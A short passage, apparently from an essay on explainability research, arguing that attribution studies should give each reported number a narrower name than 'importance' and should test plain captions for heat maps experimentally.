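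Attribution research could keep "importance" as the general word for the subject, as long as each reported number has a plain, narrower name, such as "removal effect" or "share of the output". For lay readers, a caption such as "how far the score falls without this word" would be shorter than a definition and more informative than "importance". A single standard still makes sense within one benchmark or application, where everyone has the same question.

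This combination seems better than any of the proposals alone, but that judgement is based on argument rather than experiment. Neither the papers that propose formal definitions nor Sarpong and Commey tested whether their proposals lead people to misread fewer heat maps. An experiment like Schuff and colleagues' could test this by showing people the same colours with different captions.
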